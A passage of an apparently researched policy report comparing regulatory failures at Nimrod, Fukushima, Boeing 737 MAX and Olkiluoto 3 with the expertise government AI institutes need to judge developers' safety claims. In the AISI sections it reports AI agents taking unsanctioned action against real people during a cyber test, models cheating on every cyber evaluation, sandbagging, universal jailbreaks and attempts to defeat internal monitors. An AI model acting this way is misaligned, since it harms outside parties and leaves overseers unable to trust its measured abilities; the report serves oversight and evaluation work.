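Gaps in the rules were easier to fill than vacant posts. According to the MAA External Audit Panel, the authority had never been fully staffed since its creation, and keeping people's qualifications and experience current was "an ongoing challenge" in the project teams. The military's manual on safety cases for aircraft, *MASSC Issue 3*, now includes a chapter on common pitfalls that uses the Nimrod as its example. Reading it should help a new official recognise a bad safety case, but they will not learn from it how a particular aircraft works, such as where its fuel goes.

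### Fukushima: a regulator that knew less than the operator

Japan's nuclear regulator before 2011, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Like the rest of the Japanese civil service, the agency moved its officials between posts every few years, so an official could arrive from an unrelated job and leave at about the time they had learned enough to challenge a reactor operator. Many of the specialists worked for a separate technical support organisation, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization.

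Japan's nuclear regulator had to judge whether the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had protected its Fukushima Daiichi plant against tsunamis. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the plant and knocked out almost all its electrical power, and three reactors melted down. In July 2012 an independent commission set up by Japan's parliament and chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa reported that the accident was man-made.

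The commission found that both TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. The agency knew that TEPCO had done nothing about the risk, but gave it no specific instructions. Japanese regulators had earlier decided that operators need not plan for a long loss of all power, because it was so unlikely, and had then asked the operators to write the justification for this decision.

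The commission concluded that the operators had captured their regulators, partly because the regulators knew less than the operators. It is hard for a regulator to stay independent without expertise. An official who cannot find the flaw in an engineer's argument has to either accept it or reject it without giving a reason, and it is difficult to keep rejecting a large company's arguments that way for long.

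Ignorance does not fully explain the failure, though, because the regulators knew about the danger in outline, and in 2006 the agency already knew enough to act. In 2008, TEPCO calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, far above what the plant was designed for, but it did not give the agency this figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster. A more expert regulator might have produced its own estimate, but it would still have needed the will to act on it.

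Japan replaced the agency in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is independent of the economy ministry. The commission had recommended a "no-return rule" to stop officials from going back to ministries that promote nuclear power, and the law that created the authority included a version of it. The rule addressed the reasons officials might have for not using what they knew. To fill the gap in knowledge, the authority absorbed the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization in March 2014, and the specialists who had advised the regulator became its employees.

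### Boeing 737 MAX: experts on the manufacturer's payroll

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must judge whether a new airliner is safe enough to certify. American law lets it delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the FAA's behalf while the company pays their salaries. The FAA delegates because a company like Boeing has far more engineers who understand its aircraft than the FAA could hire.

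Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from a single sensor triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down. The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated how the FAA came to certify the design and published their final report in September 2020.

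During development, Boeing had made MCAS more powerful and extended it to low speeds. The committee's staff found that the FAA did not fully understand the system it was approving, partly because Boeing had not told it everything. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated wrongly, and considered the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA inside the company knew about the test but did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had experienced undue pressure.

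The FAA had its own experts, but the staff report describes cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against them. One dispute was over whether debris from a failing engine could cut the cables that move the MAX's rudder. That dispute was unrelated to the two crashes, but these cases suggest that more engineers would have helped only if managers had backed them.

An expert committee appointed by the Department of Transportation concluded in January 2020 that the FAA's certification system, including delegation, was effective, although it recommended improvements. Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules in December 2020. Manufacturers now have to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, and the FAA has to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf. The law also protects those employees from interference and authorises money for the FAA to hire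 more specialists.

### Olkiluoto 3: requirements lost in the supply chain

In 2006, long before any fuel was on site, the Finnish nuclear regulator, STUK, investigated the construction of the Olkiluoto 3 reactor after finding faults in the concrete of the base slab and in the manufacture of the reactor building's steel liner. STUK found that the main supplier had hired subcontractors with no nuclear experience and had not made clear to them what nuclear quality standards would involve. Without that explanation, even a competent concrete firm will pour ordinary concrete. The licensee had not corrected the problem in time. These failures were among many reasons the reactor began regular operation about 14 years late, in 2023.

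### Which function failed

| Function | Where it failed |
|---|---|
| Specifying | UKAEA had no comprehensive waste strategy from which to order work. Olkiluoto 3's subcontractors did not know what nuclear standards required. |
| Supervising | The Nimrod team did not read the reports it had paid for. The FAA relied on Boeing employees who did not pass on what they knew. |
| Understanding | UKAEA probably did not know some of its plants' risks. The Nimrod team rated the hot duct "tolerable". Japan's regulators could not match TEPCO's engineers. The FAA did not grasp how MCAS had changed. |
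| Being heard | Officials dismissed the 1998 warning about the Nimrod force. FAA managers overruled their own engineers. |

More technical staff would have helped most with understanding, and to some extent with specifying. They would have helped less with supervision, where the Nimrod team mainly needed someone with the time and inclination to read the documents, and least where experts were already on staff but lost the argument. Recruiting excellent researchers therefore solves only part of the problem for a government AI institute, because the officials who receive their findings can still set them aside.

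The Japanese regulator knew about the tsunami risk and had the power to order a remedy, but did not order one. Its inaction therefore does not fit any of the four.

### What accident inquiries cannot prove

Inquiries are set up after disasters, so these cases leave out the ill-informed ministries that avoided one. They therefore cannot show on their own that weak customers cause disasters.

Inquiries into disasters cannot show on their own whether weak in-house expertise makes disasters more likely. Suppose 100 organisations have weak expertise and 100 have strong expertise, and over some period 5% of the weak ones and 1% of the strong ones have a disaster. Five of the six resulting inquiries will find weak expertise. Now suppose expertise makes no difference and every organisation has a 1% chance of disaster, but 500 are weak and 100 are strong. Five of the six inquiries will again find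 weak expertise.

Audits carried out before a disaster show some of the missing cases, in which the customer was weak but had not failed. Dounreay was a weak customer, but its regulators still judged it safe for the time being. The same was true of British Energy's two licensees in 1999. Weak customers can evidently operate for years without a disaster. But these audits are a poor sample, because the regulators chose organisations they were already worried about.

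Hindsight makes the missed fire hazard look more obvious than it was. Haddon-Cave is confident that a careful safety case would have found it and prevented the loss of XV230. He is probably right, since the hazard was on BAE Systems' own list. But he already knew which entry to look at, whereas a careful official in 2004 would have had to pick it out from all the other open hazards.

Missing expertise was also never the only cause. Haddon-Cave counts seven factors behind the Nimrod accident, including the outsourced safety case, the original design, a history of fuel leaks that had come to seem normal, and the heavy use of an ageing aircraft. He thinks XV230 would probably no longer have been flying in 2006 if its replacement had arrived on time. By that test, late procurement was as much a cause of the accident as the missing engineers were. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* concedes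 that it is difficult to identify the effect of any one of the ten organisational changes that weakened the ministry's safety system, which include the loss of engineering skills.

Different inquiries have described the same mechanism. Lord Cullen, who investigated the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, heard from a senior railway inspector that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". Another witness told him that auditors chased paper trails, perhaps because they lacked the skill to do more. Both failings recurred a few years later in the Nimrod case, which Haddon-Cave investigated. The two inquiries were not entirely independent, since Haddon-Cave had Lord Cullen's help and cites his report. This repetition shows that the mechanism is real and not peculiar to one industry, but not how often a weak customer comes to harm.

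Testing whether competence matters requires comparing many inspectors or regulators, including those that have not had failures. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 private audits of working conditions in suppliers' factories and found that less experienced and less trained teams reported fewer violations. This is good evidence that competence affects what an inspector sees, but weaker evidence about safety, because the study counts reported violations and not the harm that followed.

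The same study found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit, and a field experiment isolates that kind of influence better. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 industrial plants with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. The auditors came from the same profession as before and had mostly lacked a reason to use their skills, the same problem the House committee's staff described at Boeing.

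*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues, compares federal and state bank supervisors in the United States, using a rule that makes them take turns examining the same banks on a fixed schedule. Because the bank stays the same, differences in the ratings mostly reflect the supervisor. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and more banks failed where state supervisors were more lenient. The paper attributes the gap partly to differences in the supervisors' resources, and also to the greater weight that state supervisors gave to the local economy, but it could not determine how much of the gap came from expertise. A similar comparison of nuclear regulators would have very few accidents to analyze, because serious nuclear accidents are far rarer than bank failures.

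## What a government AI institute has to be able to judge

When an AI company releases a powerful new model, it usually publishes a report on the dangers it tested for. The company chooses the tests, runs them and writes up the results, and it wants people to use the model. Governments set up AI institutes partly so that someone outside the company could judge whether such a report is right.

### AISI, CAISSI and the EU AI Office

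The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government, with more than 100 technical staff. It says it tests leading models before and after release, researches ways to make them safer, and informs policymakers in Britain and allied countries. It is not a regulator. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that only new legislation could give it one.

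No other British body approves models before release. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti raised this with the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and contrasted AI with medicines. He replied that regulators mostly check after release whether a product complies with the law, while AISI assesses models before release and helps developers reduce the risks (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, transcript, 2026).

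AISI's American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. It also tests models, sometimes jointly with AISI, but has no power of its own to license or block them. In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

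The US government has influenced releases anyway. That same month, OpenAI restricted the release of a new model at the Trump administration's request (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). In September the White House issued an executive order on "super intelligence" together with an industry accord, and the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

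The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much stronger powers. It oversees the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Those rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the rules began have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act's strictest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, including a description of how the developer trained the model. It can also test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can tell the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw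 or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, a developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a model.

The last item in the British definition of an intelligent customer is to accept the work "or not". Of these three bodies, only the AI Office has a legal way to refuse. If AISI concludes that a model is dangerous, it can tell the company and the government, but the company may still release it.

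### The customer's functions applied to AI

Like a nuclear operator acting as an intelligent customer, an AI institute must judge safety work that somebody else did, and most of the customer's functions have an equivalent at an institute. But institutes are not customers in the nuclear sense, because they do not take over responsibility for the models they test.

| Intelligent customer function | What an AI institute does | Skills it needs |
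|---|---|---|
| Specify the work | Chooses which dangers to test for and what result would be worrying | Expertise in the danger itself, such as hacking or biology, and in designing experiments |
| Supervise the work | Mostly runs tests of its own | Software engineering, getting a model to perform at its best, and keeping it contained |
| Understand the result | Reads the developer's safety report or safety case | Statistics, and knowledge of how developers build and train models |
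| Find what is missing | Asks which tests the developer did not run, and what its tests could not detect | Experience of running such tests and seeing them go wrong |
| Accept or reject | Advises ministers or other officials, who may or may not have the power to act | Clear writing, honesty about uncertainty, and knowledge of what the government can do |

The second row departs furthest from nuclear practice. A licensee can send an engineer to watch a contractor at work, but an institute can rarely watch a company train or test a model, so it repeats some of the testing. One exception is an AISI team that has tried to defeat the systems AI companies use internally to monitor their models, according to AISI's list of publications. In general, though, ONR's rule that a customer must be able to challenge an analysis but need not be able to produce it is of limited help to an institute that produces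 its own.

Running the tests can itself be dangerous. In 2026 AISI disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It has since tightened the security of its test environment and investigated why one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, behaved as it did. Like a licensee, an institute that runs such tests needs people who can control a hazardous operation.

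Reading a developer's safety case takes a different skill. In 2024 AISI published a template for an "inability" argument, the part of a safety case which argues that a model cannot do a particular kind of harm. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed all five attempts at a simulated cyberattack, and concludes that the model can't carry one out. If the model in fact succeeds one time in ten, it would still fail five times in a row with a probability of 59% (0.9⁵), so the developer would more likely than not publish a false reassurance, even with no mistake in its arithmetic. An attacker who could try 50 times would have a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9⁵⁰).

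To be 95% confident that the success rate is below one in ten, the developer would need to see 29 failures in a row. This assumes the attempts are independent, an assumption that failed for the two cooling pumps. If a bug in the test software stops the model from getting started, all 29 attempts will fail for the same reason and provide no evidence about the model's success rate.

A reviewer should also ask how much computing power the developer allowed for each attempt. AISI has found that raising the usual limits changes both the measured ability of AI agents and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve. The report under review may well not mention the limit. A reviewer who has run such tests will probably think to ask about it, but one who has only read about them may not.

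### The evaluation of Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company did not release the model to the public because it feared people could use it to find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and that it published its findings six days after the announcement.

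AISI may have tested the model for more than six days, since it could have received the model before Anthropic announced it. Either way, AISI could not have built its tests from scratch in that time. It had been studying the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023 and had made its tests harder as the models improved.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second is a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for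 the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

With three successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A month later AISI tested a newer version of the model, and Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes the result as 6 out of 10. The apparent doubling could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get six or more of the nine about 18% of the time. The newer version also finished a second simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished that simulation before, so the improvement was probably real, but an adviser should not tell a minister that the danger had doubled in a month.

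AISI concluded from its April results that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had been given network access. The test may overstate the danger, because the simulation had no defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. The test may also understate the danger, because the model was still improving when it reached its computing limit and would probably have scored higher with more computing power.

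AISI also did not conclude from the model's failure in the industrial simulation that it was unable to attack industrial equipment. The model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, so the failure showed little about that ability. Noticing this required someone to check where each attempt ended as well as the score.

High scores need the same scrutiny. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats can get credit for a task without the skill the task is supposed to measure, and evaluators cannot detect this from the score alone.

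The Mythos evaluation is good evidence that AISI can specify a test, run it and interpret the result. It is weaker evidence that AISI can overrule a developer, because Anthropic had already decided that the model was too dangerous for general release, and AISI's findings supported that decision. The evaluation therefore did not show how AISI would perform when an intelligent customer is most useful, which is when a supplier wrongly says that something is safe.

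### Safeguards that failed in every system

The AI Security Institute's work on safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests, comes closer to that situation. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI reported that it had found a "universal jailbreak" in every system it tested. A universal jailbreak is a technique that overrides the safeguards across a range of harmful requests. AISI passes its findings on to the companies, which try to fix the problems.

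The same report found that safeguards are improving, since experts need more time to break some of them. The government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, adds that protection still varies between companies. In 2026, AISI's team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

Measuring safeguards in hours of expert time makes the result depend on the expert's skill. If AISI's best people left, less skilled replacements would take longer to break into each model, and the safeguards would appear to have improved. If the replacements were bad enough, they would find nothing, and AISI might report that a system was secure. A successful break-in proves that a safeguard has a weakness, whoever did it, but how much a failed attempt shows depends on the skill of the people who tried. An institute therefore cannot use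 its own results to check whether it is still competent.

### What expertise cannot replace

AISI can test a model thoroughly from the outside without learning how the company made it. For that, it depends on what the company chooses to share. The New York Times reports that AISI's researchers do not receive information about how companies train and create the top models, but AISI says on its website that it has "privileged access" to companies' "development approaches". Both could be true if companies discuss their methods with AISI but do not hand over the details.

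A model's behaviour in a test can mislead because the developer may have trained it on similar tests, or because the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms. Training records could also help to detect these problems. The EU AI Office can demand a description of a model's training, but AISI can only ask for one.

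An institute can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, because anyone can download and run them. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart jointly evaluated one such model, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability. To test closed models before release, an institute needs the developer's cooperation, which proved fragile for AISI in September 2026.

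On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. By then Anthropic had already kept one new model, Mythos 5.1, from AISI. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Politico (cited in Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). The head of that office was also helping to run CAISSI, according to a report cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The stated aim was to ensure that American systems were secure before partners got the models (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the same policy applied to every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

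On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned "after 17 days". That is the time between the two newspaper reports, so AISI may have gone without new models for longer. The White House must have made its request before Politico heard about it, and Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 even earlier. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes the case reported in September as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

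The evidence for the request is fairly strong, because a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have Anthropic's model. The evidence for the reversal is thinner. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes it entirely to the Telegraph, and President Trump's representatives and both companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

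Narayan (2026) gave the British government's account on 12 October in a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. He reported that ministers had been working with the companies and the US government "to retain access" to models before release, but did not mention the request or any interruption. He confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models but named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Press reports had not named Google among the companies that received the request. The statement therefore confirms that AISI had some of the newest models by 12 October, but not that Anthropic and OpenAI had resumed sharing theirs.

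AISI kept working during the dispute and published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, but it risked losing early access to models. Once a model is on sale, AISI can test it as any customer could, but the company can no longer fix problems before the public gets the model.

Expertise helps an institute get access in normal times. Companies have a reason to cooperate with AISI because they learn about their own weaknesses from it, and AISI probably would not have received Mythos Preview in April if Anthropic had thought its testers were incompetent. But in September AISI had the same testers, and their skill mattered much less to the companies than a request from their own government.

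### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

To get permission, a nuclear licensee has to convince the regulator that its plant is safe. In Britain and the United States, AI developers have no such duty towards AISI or CAISI. A developer can release a system without convincing AISI that it is safe, even if AISI has found a problem. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quotes Narayan telling AI companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system," whereas ONR would make this a condition of the licence.

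An AI institute may therefore need more expertise than a nuclear regulator. A nuclear regulator that does not understand a licensee's argument can demand a better one, or require the licensee to install more equipment. AISI has to find the danger itself and then persuade people who are not obliged to act on its findings.

The science is also less settled. Engineers have a standard model of common cause failure, with typical values that a sceptical customer can look up, but there is nothing comparable for the chance that an AI agent will act against its instructions. In July 2026, the international network of AI institutes was still drawing up lists of open questions about how to measure AI systems. Many of the methods an institute would use do not exist yet, so it needs researchers who can invent them, and those are the people AI companies most want to employ.

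Models also change much faster than reactors. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete on their own. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. If AISI built a test with tasks ten times as long as current models can manage, models would catch up in a little over two years at the slower rate and in less than 16 months at the faster one. Models caught up with AISI's two simulated attacks in even less time. No model finished either of them before April 2026, and by mid-May one model had finished both.

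A licensee's engineers can spend 20 years learning one plant, and most of what they learn stays true, but an AI tester's knowledge of a model may be obsolete within months. The fast turnover does give testers more practice. AISI's staff test many models a year and soon find out whether their predictions were right, whereas a nuclear inspector may spend a whole career without seeing the accident that a safety case is meant to prevent.

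Finally, only a handful of companies, most of them American, make the most advanced models. A licensee that distrusts a contractor's analysis can often hire another firm, but an institute that falls out with one of these companies cannot get the same model elsewhere. This could make it reluctant to publish harsh findings. AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, but much of that research concerns weapons and cyberattacks, which is reason enough to keep it private.

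These differences weaken the parts of nuclear practice that rely on a licence, but not the reason for having intelligent customers.

### Legal power or expertise

The September dispute suggests that AISI's main problem is a lack of legal power, since it had the staff and the tests but still could not be sure of getting the models. On this view, governments should worry less about hiring brilliant researchers and more about passing a law that requires companies to submit their models. Such a law would also make the institute less dependent on the goodwill of the companies it criticises. However, while a British law could stop a company from selling an untested model in Britain, it would be harder to enforce against an American company that decided, at its own government's request, to delay its launch there.

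Narayan (2026) makes the opposite argument in a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. He recalls that Parliament passed laws to protect children in factories during the Industrial Revolution, but that they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 the state created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. This history only partly supports his argument, because the inspectorate was short of staff more than knowledge, and it had a law to enforce, which AISI does not.

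The FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX is a better example of a regulator having power without understanding. Japan's nuclear regulator showed before Fukushima that even having both is not always enough.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three proposals by members of the US Congress to give the government more power over AI. None was law as of early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, but the proposals would require different amounts of expertise.

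Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This puts the burden of proof on the company, as in nuclear licensing. A cautious regulator could protect itself by refusing whatever it did not understand, but only for a while, because companies would challenge refusals that came without good technical reasons. A regulator that could not give those reasons would probably end up approving almost everything.

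Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the regulator block a dangerous model but would set no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have to rely more on its own judgement of what counts as dangerous. Of the three proposals, this one would probably be the most demanding for the regulator's staff each time they wanted to block a model.

The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could see how a company trains and tests its models, which AISI mostly cannot do. Unlike the FAA's representatives at Boeing, they would be paid by the government, so they would have less reason to keep quiet about a worrying test result. But they would still need to be able to recognise such a result, working alongside company staff who knew far more about the model.

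Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months. That would give the regulator time to recruit, but if AI models' hacking ability kept doubling every 4.7 months, they could complete tasks about 14 times as long by the time the evaluators arrived. The regulator would therefore have to start recruiting before the powers came into force.

Whether legal power or technical competence is scarcer depends on the country. Britain has a capable institute that cannot compel anyone. The EU has had strong powers since August 2026 and now needs people who can use them well, because training records are of little use to an office that cannot interpret them. The United States is furthest from having both. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described CAISSI in November as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. If Congress created a regulator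 and staffed it at that level, the regulator could block dangerous models but would often have to rely on developers to identify them.

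## Defining the expertise needed and testing that it exists

A regulator that wants to recruit before its powers take effect must first decide whom it needs. Nuclear regulators have a written method for this. They start with the work they must do, identify the skills it requires, and compare those with the skills of their current staff. The method is good at listing the skills needed but much worse at showing whether anyone has them.

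### What the international standards require

The IAEA's GSR Part 1 requires the government to give the regulator the competence and resources to fulfil its legal duties. The regulator must write a human resources plan that states how many staff it needs and what knowledge, skills and abilities are essential. The plan must cover recruitment and include a strategy for coping when qualified people leave. The regulator must also have a training programme based on an analysis of the skills it needs.

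These requirements let each country decide how many staff to employ and in which specialisms. GSG-12, the IAEA's 2018 guide on staffing, recommends that people who review safety cases have a strong understanding of how the facility works and experience of using safety assessment methods. It also recommends that regulators employ specialists in human and organisational factors, who study how management and working conditions contribute to accidents.

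Regulators should repeat the analysis periodically and after any substantial change, and should account for new technologies in their planning. AI changes so quickly that an AI institute would need to repeat the analysis almost continuously.

### From functions to skills

IAEA's *Managing Regulatory Body Competence*, a 2013 report, explains how to do the analysis. It defines competence as the combination of knowledge, skills and attitudes that a person needs for a particular job. A regulator has five main functions: reviewing safety cases, authorising facilities, inspecting them, enforcing the rules and writing new ones. Managers break each function into tasks and work out which competences each task requires. The competences fall into four groups, which the IAEA calls quadrants:

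- the law, the regulator's policies and its management system;
- technical disciplines, from basic physics to specialisms such as reliability analysis;
- regulatory practice, such as how to examine a safety case or plan an inspection;
- personal abilities, including analytical thinking, communication and teamwork.

Managers then set the level each task needs. "Basic" means general competence in the area, "medium" is enough for routine cases, and "high" is for more sophisticated ones. Staff assess their own levels, individually or as a team, and managers add what they know from performance reviews. Any shortfall is a competence gap. Senior managers rank the gaps by their importance for safety and decide whether to train people, move them between posts, recruit or hire outside help. The IAEA offers a software tool, SARCoN, that presents the questions and adds up the answers.

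In the report's sample analyses, the IAEA marks every technical area as critical for judging whether a licensee's documents show that a facility is safe, but none as critical for deciding whether to grant, suspend or withdraw the licence. A footnote still expects staff making those decisions to have some technical skills. In 2018 the IAEA's GSG-12 went further, recommending that staff who issue authorisations also have a strong understanding of what they are authorising. The later advice seems better, because a reviewer who finds a serious flaw still has to convince whoever signs the licence, and this is harder if that person cannot follow the argument.

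The IAEA based the method on expert opinion and on a questionnaire that 20 regulators answered. The method therefore reflects what regulators consider good practice, which is weaker support than evidence that regulators who use it catch more mistakes.

### A claim about biological weapons

Suppose an AI developer claims that its new model gives no meaningful help to an untrained person who wants to make a biological weapon, and cites a study of 40 volunteers with no laboratory experience. The volunteers attempted a harmless laboratory task that takes similar skills, half with the model's help and half with only the internet. The group with the model did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the developer concludes that the model does not help.

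An AI institute has to judge whether the evidence supports the claim. It needs a laboratory biologist to assess whether the harmless task is a fair substitute, since a beginner might complete the task and still fail at a step that only a weapon requires, or might fail at the task and still be able to make the weapon. It also needs an engineer who knows how to get a model to perform at its best, and who will ask whether the developer switched off the safeguards for the study. If the model refused to answer the volunteers' questions, the study measured its refusals, which a determined attacker might get around.

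It also needs a statistician. Suppose the model triples the true success rate, from 10% without it to 30% with it. With 20 people in each group, a standard significance test would detect this difference only about a third of the time. The developer would need about 62 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The study's failure to find a significant effect is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

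The institute can now compare what it needs with what it has. The ratings below are invented.

| Competence | Level needed | Best level on staff | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology and biosecurity | High | Basic | Recruit, or borrow someone from a government laboratory |
| Experimental design and statistics | High | High | Train a second person, because only one has this skill |
| Getting a model to perform at its best | High | High | None needed |
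| Examining a safety argument | Medium | Basic | Train staff on past cases |
| Secrecy rules and the institute's legal powers | Medium | Medium | None needed |
| Willingness to contradict a respected developer | High | Unknown | Observe staff in real or simulated disputes |

An institute full of excellent machine-learning researchers could learn from such a table that its next recruit should be a biologist. But the third column depends on the judgement of the people who filled it in. If the institute has only one statistician, nobody else there can tell whether a rating of "high" for statistics is correct. Self-assessment is also least reliable where the gap is largest, because people who know little about a subject such as biosecurity may not realise it.

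The last row is difficult for a different reason. The IAEA counts attitudes as part of competence but concedes that training cannot fully teach them, and a CV gives little evidence of whether someone will stand up to a company they admire.

### How regulators check the result

Most of the ways regulators check their own competence rely on opinion or paperwork. The IAEA suggests evaluating training by asking the trainees, their trainers, their line managers and the companies they regulate. A company can usefully report that an inspector misunderstood its plant, but it has less reason to complain about one who overlooked a problem.

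Internal auditors are more independent. At ONR, a board committee receives reports from the Government Internal Audit Agency and from ONR's own regulatory assurance team, according to ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026). One audit that year found that ONR's process for dealing with whistleblowers was fit for purpose overall and that staff had followed ONR's guidance, but that governance and resourcing needed to improve. An audit of this kind can establish that inspectors followed the procedure for reviewing a safety case, but the auditor would have to review the safety case too to check that they reached the right conclusion.

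The most independent check is a peer review by foreign regulators, which the IAEA organises at a government's request. The country first assesses itself against the IAEA's standards and sends the team its documents. The reviewers then visit, interview officials and issue recommendations and suggestions. A follow-up mission later checks what the country has done about them. Britain had its main review in October 2019 and its follow-up in January 2024, under a Canadian team leader with a French deputy.

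These teams can be blunt about staff shortages. In 2019 one found that Armenia's nuclear regulator faced "a critical situation" over staffing (Dalton, 2019). Another found that some British regulators did not have enough staff and that some had cut back their oversight because of vacancies (IAEA, 2024), although a government policy document had stated that the legal framework gave all of them enough money and staff.

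But the follow-up mission lasted about a week and covered more than ten regulators, so the reviewers mostly had to judge arrangements and staffing levels, which can be poor evidence of competence. The Scottish Environment Protection Agency is an example. In 2019 the reviewers told it to develop a competence framework, a training plan and a human resources plan for its radioactive substances unit. By 2024 it had the framework and a directory of training courses, but no human resources plan, and a quarter of the unit's posts were vacant. The IAEA team closed the recommendation anyway, citing "progress made and confidence in effective completion".

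### What reviewers found about ONR

The IAEA's 2019 recommendations on staffing concerned British bodies other than ONR: the Scottish agency, the Health and Safety Executive, and the Care Quality Commission, which inspects how hospitals use radiation. World Nuclear News' *UK strengthens nuclear regulation, IAEA mission finds* reports that by 2024 Britain had dealt with 19 of the 24 recommendations across all subjects, and that the team made six new findings. These results are mildly reassuring about ONR, but the reviewers did not measure how well its inspectors judge safety cases.

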